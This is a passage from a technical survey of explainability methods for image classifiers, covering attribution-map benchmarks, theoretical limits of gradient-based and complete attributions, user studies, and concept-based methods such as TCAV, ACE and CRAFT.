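The average correlation of 0.35 between the backbones' rankings has a 95% confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.48, so rankings carry over a little from one backbone to another. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, the correlation was only 0.17. The Pointing Game measures location, so we can't conclude from this result whether rankings by faithfulness carry over better.

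Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each position separately, scored 0.97 on ResNet-50 but only 0.49 on ViT-B/16, below the score for a random point. Its weights are fractions built from higher-order derivatives. Nishankar and colleagues argue that when every token attends to every other, the denominators can come close to zero, which makes the weights extremely large.

The benchmark also measured stability by changing each image slightly and recording how much the map changed. Attention rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, scoring 0.09 (lower is better), compared with 1.94 for Grad-CAM and 17.2 for Grad-CAM++. But rollout's Pointing Game score was 0.64, hardly better than a random point. Stability alone is easy to achieve, since a method that produced the same map for every image would be perfectly stable.

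These figures are imprecise. The benchmark used one random seed and only three altered copies per image for the stability scores. When Nishankar and colleagues reran Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 with different code, its average stability score was 0.27 instead of 1.94. The backbones also range from about 9 million to 88 million weights, so differences between them could come from design, size or both.

The number of images is also uncertain. The HiLRP paper reports nearly all the same Pointing Game scores and gives 100 images for its full comparison. The faithfulness correlations also fit a number smaller than 1,000, because with 1,000 images chance alone would leave nearly all the averages within about 0.02 of zero, and many are further away. Gaps as large as the one between 1.00 and 0.55 would be too large to attribute to chance with either number of images, but gaps of a few hundredths may not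 be.

### Why Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT

EfficientViT replaces softmax attention with linear attention, which takes less compute. The HiLRP paper says this leaves no final spatial feature map for Grad-CAM to use. The benchmark, which shares four authors with the HiLRP paper, contradicts this. Nishankar and colleagues found that EfficientViT has a final feature map of 7 by 7 positions, the same size as Swin's.

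The benchmark's explanation is that linear attention spreads information so evenly that positions become hard to tell apart. Over 20 images, the strength of the final features, relative to its average, varied about half as much between positions as it did in Swin. This fits the failure but doesn't establish its cause, because the two networks also differ in other ways.

### Larger models

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested whether larger networks produce attribution maps that better locate the relevant region of an image. They trained or fine-tuned 11 ResNet, DenseNet and vision transformer models with 7 million to 303 million weights. They used pet photographs and two sets of chest X-rays, all with masks marking the relevant region.

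They applied five attribution methods and two localization measures. One measures the share of top-ranked pixels that lie inside the mask, using as many pixels as the mask contains. The other also rewards negative scores outside the mask. Of 90 comparisons of model sizes within a family, 42 showed a statistically significant difference, and the largest model came first in only 11. Most of the differences were very small.

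The study is a weak test of whether scale improves attribution maps, because the maps generally localized poorly to begin with. On the first measure, a random ranking would score the mask's average share of the image, about 0.30 for the pets, and the five methods scored only 0.31 to 0.35 on ViT-B/16. The study also included only two vision transformers, both pretrained. It doesn't support the idea that scale improves maps, but it can't rule out an effect for methods that localize well.

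The most striking case is X-rays of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. ViT-B/16 separated sick from healthy patients fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). But at most 2.6% of its maps' top-ranked pixels lay inside the marked areas, which cover 1.4% of the image on average. We can't tell from a localization score whether the network relied on something else in the X-rays or the maps failed to show what it relied on.

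### Why good localization does not show faithfulness

A localization score compares a map with a person's annotation, without using the network. If the network recognizes boats by the water around them, as in the earlier example, a faithful map highlights the water and gets a poor score.

In practice, a change that raises one kind of score can also lower the other. BiCAM has a setting that controls how evenly it spreads the class token's attention. On the VOC photographs, spreading it more evenly raised the patch-removal score from 0.463 to 0.490 but lowered the overlap with the object masks from 0.370 to 0.206. Su and Luo kept the setting with the better overlap, which produces the less faithful map if patch removal is the better guide to faithfulness.

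Schinagl and colleagues ran an experiment in which they knew what the network had learned. They added a small white circle to every training photograph of sunglasses and fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on these images. The network then recognized the sunglasses in every test photograph that had both sunglasses and the circle. AHA, trained on the original network, at first still highlighted features typical of sunglasses, and such a map would probably score well against an outline of the object. After they adjusted AHA for a few steps using deletion and insertion scores from the altered network, the highlight moved to the circle. This improvement would have counted as an error under any localization measure based on the sunglasses, though the evidence for it consists of example images.

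## What a user can infer from an attribution map

People usually use an attribution map to find out why the network chose one class over another, whether a small change to the image would alter the answer, whether the network relies on something irrelevant, or whether to believe the prediction. A map can leave any of these questions unanswered even if it changes with the network's weights and does well in patch-removal tests.

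### Adding the same function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that two networks can give identical probabilities for every image and still have completely different gradient maps. Take any function g of the image and add it to the logit Sᵢ of every class. The factor exp(g) cancels in the softmax, but g's gradient stays in the map:

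exp(Sᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ + g) = exp(Sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ)

∇(Sᵢ + g) = ∇Sᵢ + ∇g

If g is a large multiple of the top left pixel's brightness, that pixel dominates the map for every class, even though it doesn't affect any prediction. The argument applies to any classifier that ends in a softmax, including a vision transformer.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG-19 by altering the network without changing its probabilities. Grad-CAM maps computed from the altered logits consistently highlighted the upper left corner, while maps computed from the probabilities stayed the same. A developer could use such a change to hide what a network relies on. Heo and colleagues had already manipulated networks this way in experiments in 2019. Other researchers changed the image instead of the network and found that nearly identical photographs can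 have very different maps.

The usual reply is to explain a quantity that g can't affect. One is the difference between two logits, Sᵢ − Sⱼ, which suits the question "why a cat rather than a dog?" but requires the user to choose the second class. Another is the probability, or its logarithm, whose gradient is

∇ log pᵢ = ∇Sᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇Sⱼ

With two classes, the gradient of the predicted class's log probability equals the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by the other class's probability. If the network assigns the predicted class a probability of 99.9%, that factor is 0.001, so the gradient nearly vanishes, and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise can then dominate it. They also show that adding a tiny, rapid ripple to the loss (the negative log probability) can greatly change the loss's gradient while hardly changing its value.

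The choice of output also affects how well ordinary methods perform. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that CAM-family methods tended to do better when explaining probabilities, and integration-based methods when explaining logits. A user therefore needs to know whether a map explains a probability or a logit.

The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't determine g, even when nobody has added a misleading one on purpose. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that gradient maps of ordinary networks still look meaningful because the logits also encode, by accident, what images of each class tend to look like. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by training a ResNet-18 so that its logits more closely matched the distribution of real images. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to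 72.2%, but the gradient maps became clearer and better at identifying pixels that the network could do without. Training in the opposite direction made the maps worse.

The modified network's maps even identified the original network's dispensable pixels better than the original's own maps did. This is evidence against treating a good pixel-removal score as proof that a map describes one particular network. The cause of the improvement remains unsettled, since simply penalizing large gradients had a similar effect.

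### Gradients on a block with no information

A gradient map can also mislead without any manipulation. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built images with the evidence in a known location. Each image stacks two blocks of 28 × 28 pixels in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains the same pattern of lines regardless of class.

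Networks trained on these images reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the uninformative block almost never changed a prediction. Yet the gradient maps of a ResNet-18 and a fully connected network highlighted both blocks. When Shah and colleagues trained new networks on images with the digit always on top, the maps highlighted only the digit. They concluded that the gradient marks where evidence appears in other images of the dataset as well as in the image being explained, an effect they call feature leakage.

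A simpler version of the task has ten inputs. One of the first five is +1 or −1, and its sign gives the class. The other nine are 0. A wide network with one hidden layer solved this task perfectly, but its gradient was equally large at all five positions where the signal could occur. Shah and colleagues proved a version of this result for infinitely wide networks.

The gradient correctly measures sensitivity here, since adding a signal at one of the four empty positions would affect the output. But a highlight doesn't show that the position supplied the evidence for this prediction.

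Networks trained to resist small adversarial changes to the image didn't have this problem, and their gradients highlighted only the digit. An attribution method's reliability may therefore depend on how the network was trained.

Shah and colleagues also tested real photographs. They kept either the pixels with the largest gradients or those with the smallest, and retrained a network on each set. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, ResNets learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients when fewer than 40% of pixels remained. Fully connected networks trained on photographs of house numbers gave the opposite result. Like ROAR, this method tests a new network instead of the original, so the two-block experiment is more direct evidence. The two-block result counts against the plain gradient, which did among the best in the randomization tests.

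### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for some common questions, completeness exposes users to such mistakes, even though it ties the scores to an actual change in the output. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, then each input's score depends only on its own function.

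The theorem concerns how a model behaves when one input changes within some range of its current value. It makes two assumptions:

- The baseline has some weight outside that range, as a black image usually does.
- The class of possible models is rich. Whatever a model does within the range, the class also contains models that do the same there but follow different piecewise linear functions outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this.

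Suppose a user sees only the input's score and has to decide between two behaviors, such as "raising this input raises the output" and "raising it lowers the output". By the theorem, no decision rule can guarantee a higher rate of correct detections than of false alarms, so none is guaranteed to do better than a coin flip.

Three models, each with a single input, show why. Each model's output is linear between the values in the table. The baseline is 0 and the actual input is 2.

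| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Model B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Model C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three outputs are 1 higher at the actual input than at the baseline, so any complete method gives the input a score of 1 in each model. But raising the input slightly raises A's output, lowers B's and leaves C's unchanged. The same problem arises with images when a model adds up one function per pixel, because linearity and completeness together fix every pixel's score in the same way.

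The plain gradient at 2 is 0.5, −1 and 0 for the three models, so it distinguishes them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. It can fail for larger ones. For example, it is zero for model C, even though C's output falls to 0 as the input moves back to the baseline.

The theorem is a worst-case result over a rich class of models, so it doesn't establish how often a complete and linear method fails on networks that people train in practice. For a purely linear model, all the common methods give the right answer. To study typical cases, Bilodeau and colleagues first considered models of the form axⁿ − x with random a. Under a mild condition on the baseline, the sign of a complete and linear score disagreed with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

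They then trained convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tested whether attribution methods could predict how the output responded when one pixel changed by up to 10% of its range. Integrated Gradients, SHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME all did little better than chance. A single pixel hardly affects such a network's output, so this is weak evidence about whether the maps can identify important regions. On tabular data with few columns, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than chance.

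*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of all the inputs can be both faithful to each model and stable, because retraining the same model with another random seed can reverse the order of importance of those correlated inputs. The paper's evidence comes mostly from tabular data.

### Querying the model directly

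A user with a precise question can often answer it without an attribution map, by changing the input and running the model again. If each random change has a 10% chance of revealing that the output depends on some part of the image, 22 changes have about a 90% chance of revealing it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for models whose output can't change too steeply. In their example, it takes about 20,000 runs to find out with over 90% reliability whether a model is sensitive to small changes in a ten-pixel watermark. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

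Someone who already suspects a particular cue needs far fewer. They can paste the watermark onto images that lack it and count how many predictions change. But they have to know what to paste, and many people use attribution maps hoping to find a cue they hadn't thought of.

### Finding a cue the network shouldn't use

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* planted a background cue in a network that distinguishes birds from dogs. Every bird in the training data appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network classified 97% of empty backgrounds as if the animals were there. Most of the 15 attribution methods assigned a substantial part of their scores to the background. For 13 of them, the structural similarity (SSIM) between the map and a mask of the background was between 0.44 and 0.70.

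The same study asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. The median ratings were:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
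| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most participants noticed that the background model's maps highlighted the wrong part of the image, yet some recommended it anyway. Participants rejected the mislabeled model more firmly, but mainly because they could see the predicted breeds were wrong. The maps were little help in detecting wrong labels. In the bird and dog experiment, maps for a mislabeled training image looked much like those from a network that had learned the correct label, with an SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99.

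Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied cases where the user doesn't know what the spurious cue is. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They counted a network as defective if adding the cue to images from other classes made it assign more than 85% of them to that class, and as normal if it did so for fewer than 10%.

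The maps highlighted the tag when it was there, but they often highlighted it for normal networks too. The table gives the SSIM between each method's maps of tagged images and a mask that marks only the tag.

| Method | Hands: defective | Hands: normal | Dogs: defective | Dogs: normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
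| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

A highlighted tag is almost no evidence that the network relies on it in the dog images, and only modest evidence in the hand images. It does give the user a hypothesis, which they can test by adding or removing the tag.

The blurred background was harder to detect, and no method revealed it reliably even when the researchers knew what to look for. Some cues may have no specific location in the image. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, which could affect the whole X-ray.

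They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. It used the same scale of 1 to 5, and only some participants were told about the possible cues beforehand. With SmoothGrad maps, the median rating of a defective model was 3 whether or not participants had been told about the cues, compared with 4 without an explanation. The maps made people a little more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the model. Only participants who knew about the cues and used a concept-based method rejected it, with a median rating of 2. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanation methods on this task, and argues that some may be effective even for unknown cues.

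### Learning to predict the classifier

Maps have helped people in other experiments. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could learn from maps how a classifier behaves. Participants saw five images with the classifier's predictions and, in most groups, attribution maps. They then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images without maps, and completed three rounds of this. None of the 1,150 people recruited saw more than one type of map. One control group saw maps that marked whatever stands out in a photograph and were made without access to the classifier.

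The percentages of correct predictions after the third round were:

| Map | Husky or wolf | Two leaf families | Kit fox or red fox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Made without the classifier | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

The husky and wolf classifier relied on backgrounds such as snow and grass. Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and occlusion significantly improved people's predictions. This is the best evidence here that maps can expose a misleading cue without anyone naming it in advance. However, the cue was easy to see because it filled much of the picture and participants could compare 15 examples. Participants also had to work out a rule, whereas the quality testers only had to approve or reject a model.

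The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped less with the leaves, but still significantly. No method helped with the foxes, for which Colin and colleagues had chosen two species that a ResNet-50 often confused.

Maps with better deletion scores were not more useful, and may even have been slightly less useful. Maps were more useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more different. Knowing where to look is nearly enough when the regions show snow and grass, but two foxes' ears look alike, so the user also needs to know what the network recognized there. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because there were only three tasks.

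Medical images often raise the same difficulty. Khosravi, a radiology resident, notes in the commentary *Beyond Explainability* that a highlighted hip joint in an X-ray could reflect the width of the joint space, the shape of the femoral head or how well the socket covers it. The X-ray experiments described here tested networks and their maps, but not whether radiologists make better diagnoses with the maps.

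### Deciding whether to believe a prediction

Many users want to know whether the classifier is right about a particular image. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies on this and related questions, with 50 participants each. In one, people saw a photograph of a bird with a Grad-CAM map for the predicted species, but not the species' name, and judged whether the prediction was correct. They accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. The study had no group without maps, so we can't tell whether the maps caused this trust, but they did little to help people spot errors.

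In a harder task, participants saw four maps of the same bird, each for a different species, and picked the one they thought belonged to the correct species. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Even a perfectly faithful map could have this problem, because it shows the evidence the classifier used, and a mistaken classifier can produce a neat-looking map for the wrong species.

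*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE for relying on finely graded ratings of vague qualities, which it considers unreliable. This objection matters less when participants choose among four maps. Kim and colleagues also found almost no correlation between participants' confidence in a prediction and how well its map located the object.

Participants still liked having explanations. On average, they said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as autonomous driving.

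## Concepts as directions in a network's activations

An attribution map can highlight a fox's ears without showing what the classifier recognized in them. Concept-based methods look for this in the activations, the numbers that a layer computes for an image. If a layer computes 2,048 numbers, each image becomes a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions. A single number often doesn't match anything a person could name, but a combination of them may. A vector v of the same length defines a direction in this space, and the product a · v measures how far an image's activations a extend in that direction. If a · v is reliably higher for striped images than for others, v can represent the concept "striped".

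### TCAV step by step

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", it works as follows:

1. Collect images that show stripes and a set of random images.
2. Run both sets through the network and record their activations at one layer.
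3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations.
4. Take the vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing toward the striped side. This is the concept activation vector v.
5. For each photograph of a zebra, compute the derivative of the zebra logit along v.
6. Report the share of photographs for which this derivative is positive.

If h is the part of the network that turns the layer's activations a into the zebra logit, the derivative in step 5 is

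S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

Suppose the layer has only two numbers and v = (0.8, 0.6). A photograph with the gradient (2, −1) has a positive sensitivity of 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, while one with the gradient (−1, 1) has a negative sensitivity of −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2. If 80 of 100 zebra photographs have positive sensitivities, the TCAV score is 0.80.

The score describes a whole class rather than one image. Users can test any concept they have example images for, even if the network was not trained with a label for it. Kim and colleagues found that 30 pictures per concept were sometimes enough. On two widely used convolutional networks, stripes had high scores for zebras and red had high scores for fire engines. The concept "female" also had high scores for aprons, which points to a bias in the classifier.

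### The control with random images

The score of 0.80 doesn't mean much yet, because a linear classifier produces a vector for any two sets of images, including two random ones. A random vector is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so the scores of many random vectors should average about 0.5. A single random vector can still score far from 0.5, because the gradients for images of one class tend to be similar. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme case, in which no nonlinear step follows the layer. The gradient is then the same for every image, so every vector scores exactly 0 or 1.

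Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random images each time, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues compare the concept's scores with those of vectors trained to separate random images from other random images. An average of 0.80 for stripes is informative if the random vectors average 0.5, but not if they average 0.78. In one layer, the t-test rejected the concept "dotted", which had a misleadingly high score for zebras.

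Like the randomization tests for attribution maps, this control shows what scores the method produces when there is nothing to find, but it randomizes the concept rather than the weights. Suppose someone replaces the final weights w with random numbers. One layer below, the sensitivity is w · v for every zebra photograph. If v hardly changes between runs, the sign of w · v stays the same, so the score is 0 every time or 1 every time, and the effect is significant in the t-test. This result is correct for the altered network, whose logit does depend on stripes, but a significant score doesn't show that the network has learned anything about zebras.

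To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. The captions were wrong at a different rate for each network. Accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much each network relied on the picture itself, and the TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely tracked this reliance. When 50 people used Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad maps to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more to a network, they were right only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The comparison favors TCAV somewhat, because the researchers read its scores directly, while untrained viewers had to interpret the maps.

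### Gradients, signs and random seeds

TCAV takes the gradient with respect to a hidden layer's activations instead of the pixels, but saturation can still hide a concept's effect. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard et al., 2022) adds that the sensitivities get noisier the farther the layer is from the output.

Counting signs also discards the size of each sensitivity. A class with 80 tiny positive sensitivities and 20 large negative ones scores 0.80. If every sensitivity is zero, the score is 0, the same as if every sensitivity were large and negative.

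The signs also make the score unstable. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied how results vary when a user draws different random images. They proved that the variance of the vector shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images, and confirmed this on several networks, including ViT-B/16 and CLIP. But the variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling as N grew. They attribute this to images whose sensitivity is close to zero, because a tiny change in v can flip their signs. A user might get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the available random images among many runs and averaging the scores.

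Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, change the score instead. An image with sensitivity S contributes Φ(αS) rather than 0 or 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1, and α sets its steepness. With α = 1, a sensitivity of 2 contributes 0.98, while sensitivities of 0.01 and −0.01 contribute 0.504 and 0.496, so a small change in v changes the score only slightly. Assuming normally distributed sensitivities, they show that one vector trained on all the images can match the average of the many-run score with no more variance. The two recommendations are compatible, since averaging over runs helps when the score counts signs and is much less necessary with the smooth score.

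### Probe images, layers and entangled concepts

More runs don't help if the vector represents something other than its label. The vector depends on the probe dataset, which supplies the example images with and without the concept. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues computed two vectors for each of 32 concepts in one scene classifier, one from each of two datasets of labeled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. Most of the vectors separated their concept well within their own dataset. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, which is almost a right angle. For "rock", the similarity was slightly negative.

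The datasets show different things. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images but 0.5% of the ADE20k images. A linear classifier can rely on anything that happens to appear alongside the concept. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the network's training data.

They also question whether networks build their decisions from such concepts. One explanation of the class "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom". A network that recognizes bathrooms more reliably than toilets probably doesn't need to recognize the toilet first. This evidence is indirect, because they measured how learnable the concepts were on a different network from the scene classifier.

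A concept's measured effect also depends on the layer. On a ResNet-50, Nicolson and colleagues found that stripes had a positive effect on "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer and no clear effect in earlier ones, though a linear classifier could detect stripes with over 96% accuracy in all of these layers. They tested 16 concepts on six ImageNet classes. In 14% of the cases, the effect in at least a quarter of the layers had the opposite sign to the effect in the rest. They recommend testing several layers, since vectors from different layers may capture different aspects of a concept.

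Concepts can also be entangled, so that one vector represents several at once. Nicolson and colleagues showed this with artificial images of colored shapes. In one version of the dataset, only triangles could be red. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" became more similar, and "red" got a high score for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on stripes and shape. They consider this score misleading because the network classified every striped triangle in the test set correctly, whatever its color. This shows that the network can recognize striped triangles without red, but it may still have learned to use red, because red is evidence for a triangle in this dataset.

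Their medical example is more worrying. They trained a network to recognize melanoma, a skin cancer, and computed vectors for signs that dermatologists look for. The linear classifiers were only 50–65% accurate (guessing gives 50%) when the negative set was random images. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the negative set was images that experts had labeled as lacking the sign. But the vectors for opposite signs, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were then often more similar to each other than to any other vector, probably because they shared a negative set.

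This problem wasn't apparent from the TCAV scores. Many were consistent across layers, and the irregular signs had high scores for cancer, as a doctor would expect. Nicolson and colleagues still concluded that neither set of vectors could give meaningful scores. An explanation can therefore be plausible and look stable even though its vectors don't represent the concepts in their labels. To catch this, a user has to check how accurately each vector detects its concept and how similar it is to the vectors for related concepts.

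### ACE: clustering image segments

TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which finds candidate concepts without labels. ACE cuts about 50 images of one class into segments at three levels of detail, ranging from patches of texture to whole objects. It resizes each segment to fill the network's input, records its activations, and clusters segments with similar activations. It then drops segments that fit their cluster poorly and computes a TCAV score for each cluster, using the cluster's segments as examples of a concept.

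ACE identified the lettering on police vans as important and the asphalt beneath them as unimportant. For basketballs, the most important concept was the players' jerseys. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 training images of basketballs and found a jersey in 48 of them. With TCAV alone, the user would have had to suspect the jerseys beforehand.

The clusters are visually coherent. When 30 people had to find the one segment that didn't belong, they succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 97% for hand-labeled concepts. Naming the clusters was harder. For one cluster, 19 people chose "human" or "person" and eight chose "face" or "head". On average, only a little over half agreed on a word or its synonyms, so the label on an automatically found concept remains an interpretation.

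ACE has weaknesses because it cuts images into segments. It surrounds each segment with a uniform color, so the inputs are unlike the network's training images, as in the occlusion tests. Each segment can belong to only one cluster, even if it shows both fur and grass.

### CRAFT: factoring the activations

CRAFT, the method of Fel and colleagues, lets each piece of an image contain several concepts. It starts with images that the network assigned to a class, whether correctly or not, and cuts random rectangular crops from them. The activations of n crops, with p numbers each, form a matrix A with n rows and p columns. CRAFT approximates it by a product of two smaller matrices:

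A ≈ UW

Each of the r rows of W is a concept, represented as a direction in the activation space. Each row of U contains r coefficients for one crop, which measure how much of each concept the crop contains. CRAFT chooses U and W to minimize the squared error of the approximation, with no negative entries in either matrix. This technique is called non-negative matrix factorization.

Suppose W contains two concepts, (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1), and a crop has the coefficients 1 and 0.5. Its approximate activations are

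1 · (2, 0, 1) + 0.5 · (0, 3, 1) = (2, 1.5, 1.5)

The factorization has no negative values, so it describes each crop as a sum of concepts. With negative values, it could describe a crop as a lot of one concept minus some of another, which is harder for a person to interpret. The user can see what a concept looks like by viewing the crops with the highest coefficients for it. For the class "chain saw", the concepts appeared to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

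A concept in the images may not matter to the prediction, so CRAFT estimates importance separately. It multiplies the coefficients by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and records how the class logit varies. The importance of concept i is its total Sobol index, the share of that variation that would remain if all the other concepts were fixed:

importanceᵢ = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y)

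Here Y is the logit and Mᵢ is the multiplier for concept i. If Y = 3M₁ + M₂, the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. They would be the same for Y = −3M₁ + M₂, so a Sobol index doesn't show whether a concept raises or lowers the logit. But it does measure the effect of large changes, which a gradient can miss.

The last step is to locate the concept in a particular image. CRAFT computes how the concept's coefficient depends on the pixels and draws an attribution map for that coefficient instead of for the logit. In one example, a ResNet-50 misclassified an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. Two such maps highlighted the ground for the concept "dirt" and the suit for "ski pants", which people often wear when clearing snow. Any attribution method can produce these maps, and they have the same faults as the method used.

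In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) ran CRAFT on a ResNet-18 for the class "parachute". The top concept, with an importance of about 0.495, consisted of bright canopies against a blue sky. The score doesn't separate the canopy's importance from the sky's. For unclear concepts, Fel and colleagues suggest taking the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients and factoring their activations again at an earlier layer.

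They also repeated the experiment in which people learn to predict a classifier's answers. After the third round, participants with CRAFT correctly predicted 95.5% of the husky and wolf classifier's answers, compared with 72.7% for those with ACE. Grad-CAM, the best attribution map on this task, fell in between. For the leaves, CRAFT did about as well as the better attribution maps. For the two foxes, participants with CRAFT got only 49.4% right, fewer than those with no explanation, so CRAFT's concepts didn't help on the task where the attribution maps had also failed.

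Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) object in *FaCT* that CRAFT extracts concepts separately for each class, so it can't show that a network uses the same wheel concept for buses and cars. They add that the network doesn't compute its prediction from these concepts, so CRAFT can only approximate their importance and location.

### Whether the concepts are enough

A list of important concepts may leave out most of what the network uses. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposed a completeness score for this problem. Unlike completeness in Integrated Gradients, it isn't about scores adding up. A set of concepts is complete if the concept scores, such as a · v for each concept, are enough to recover the network's prediction:

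completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the network − chance)

To measure how accurate the classifier is when it has only the concept scores, a small extra network learns to turn those scores back into activations that the rest of the classifier can use. If the full classifier is 80% accurate, guessing gives 10%, and the concepts give 66%, the completeness is (0.66 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.8. ConceptSHAP then uses Shapley values to divide the completeness among the concepts. When completeness is too low, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) suggests that users label additional concepts.

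A high score doesn't show that the network uses the concepts. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) analyzes the case of a single yes-or-no concept and a model with two possible answers, where the main part of the score depends only on how well the concept predicts the model's answer. Suppose half the images contain water, and a model answers "boat" for 90% of those and "no boat" for 80% of the others. Someone who knew only whether an image contained water could guess the model's answer correctly 85% of the time, even if the model looks only at hulls. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, add that the extra network can contribute so much to the score that even random concepts do well.

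### Concept directions in a vision transformer

To find a concept vector in a vision transformer, the user must first choose which activations to use. A layer of ViT-B/16 produces 197 tokens of 768 numbers each. The concept vector can be defined over all 151,296 numbers, the class token alone, or an average of the patch tokens.

A poor choice of tokens can produce a result that looks meaningful. The final patch tokens of ViT-B/16 have no effect on the logits, so every derivative along a vector in those tokens is zero, and the TCAV score is 0. A user would normally read this as a strong negative effect, and a test against 0.5 would support that reading. Comparing the concept with vectors from random images reveals the mistake, because they also score 0. With CLIP, the user also has to choose a text. For zebra images, Wenkmann and Garreau took the derivative of the similarity between the image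 and the text "a photo of a zebra".

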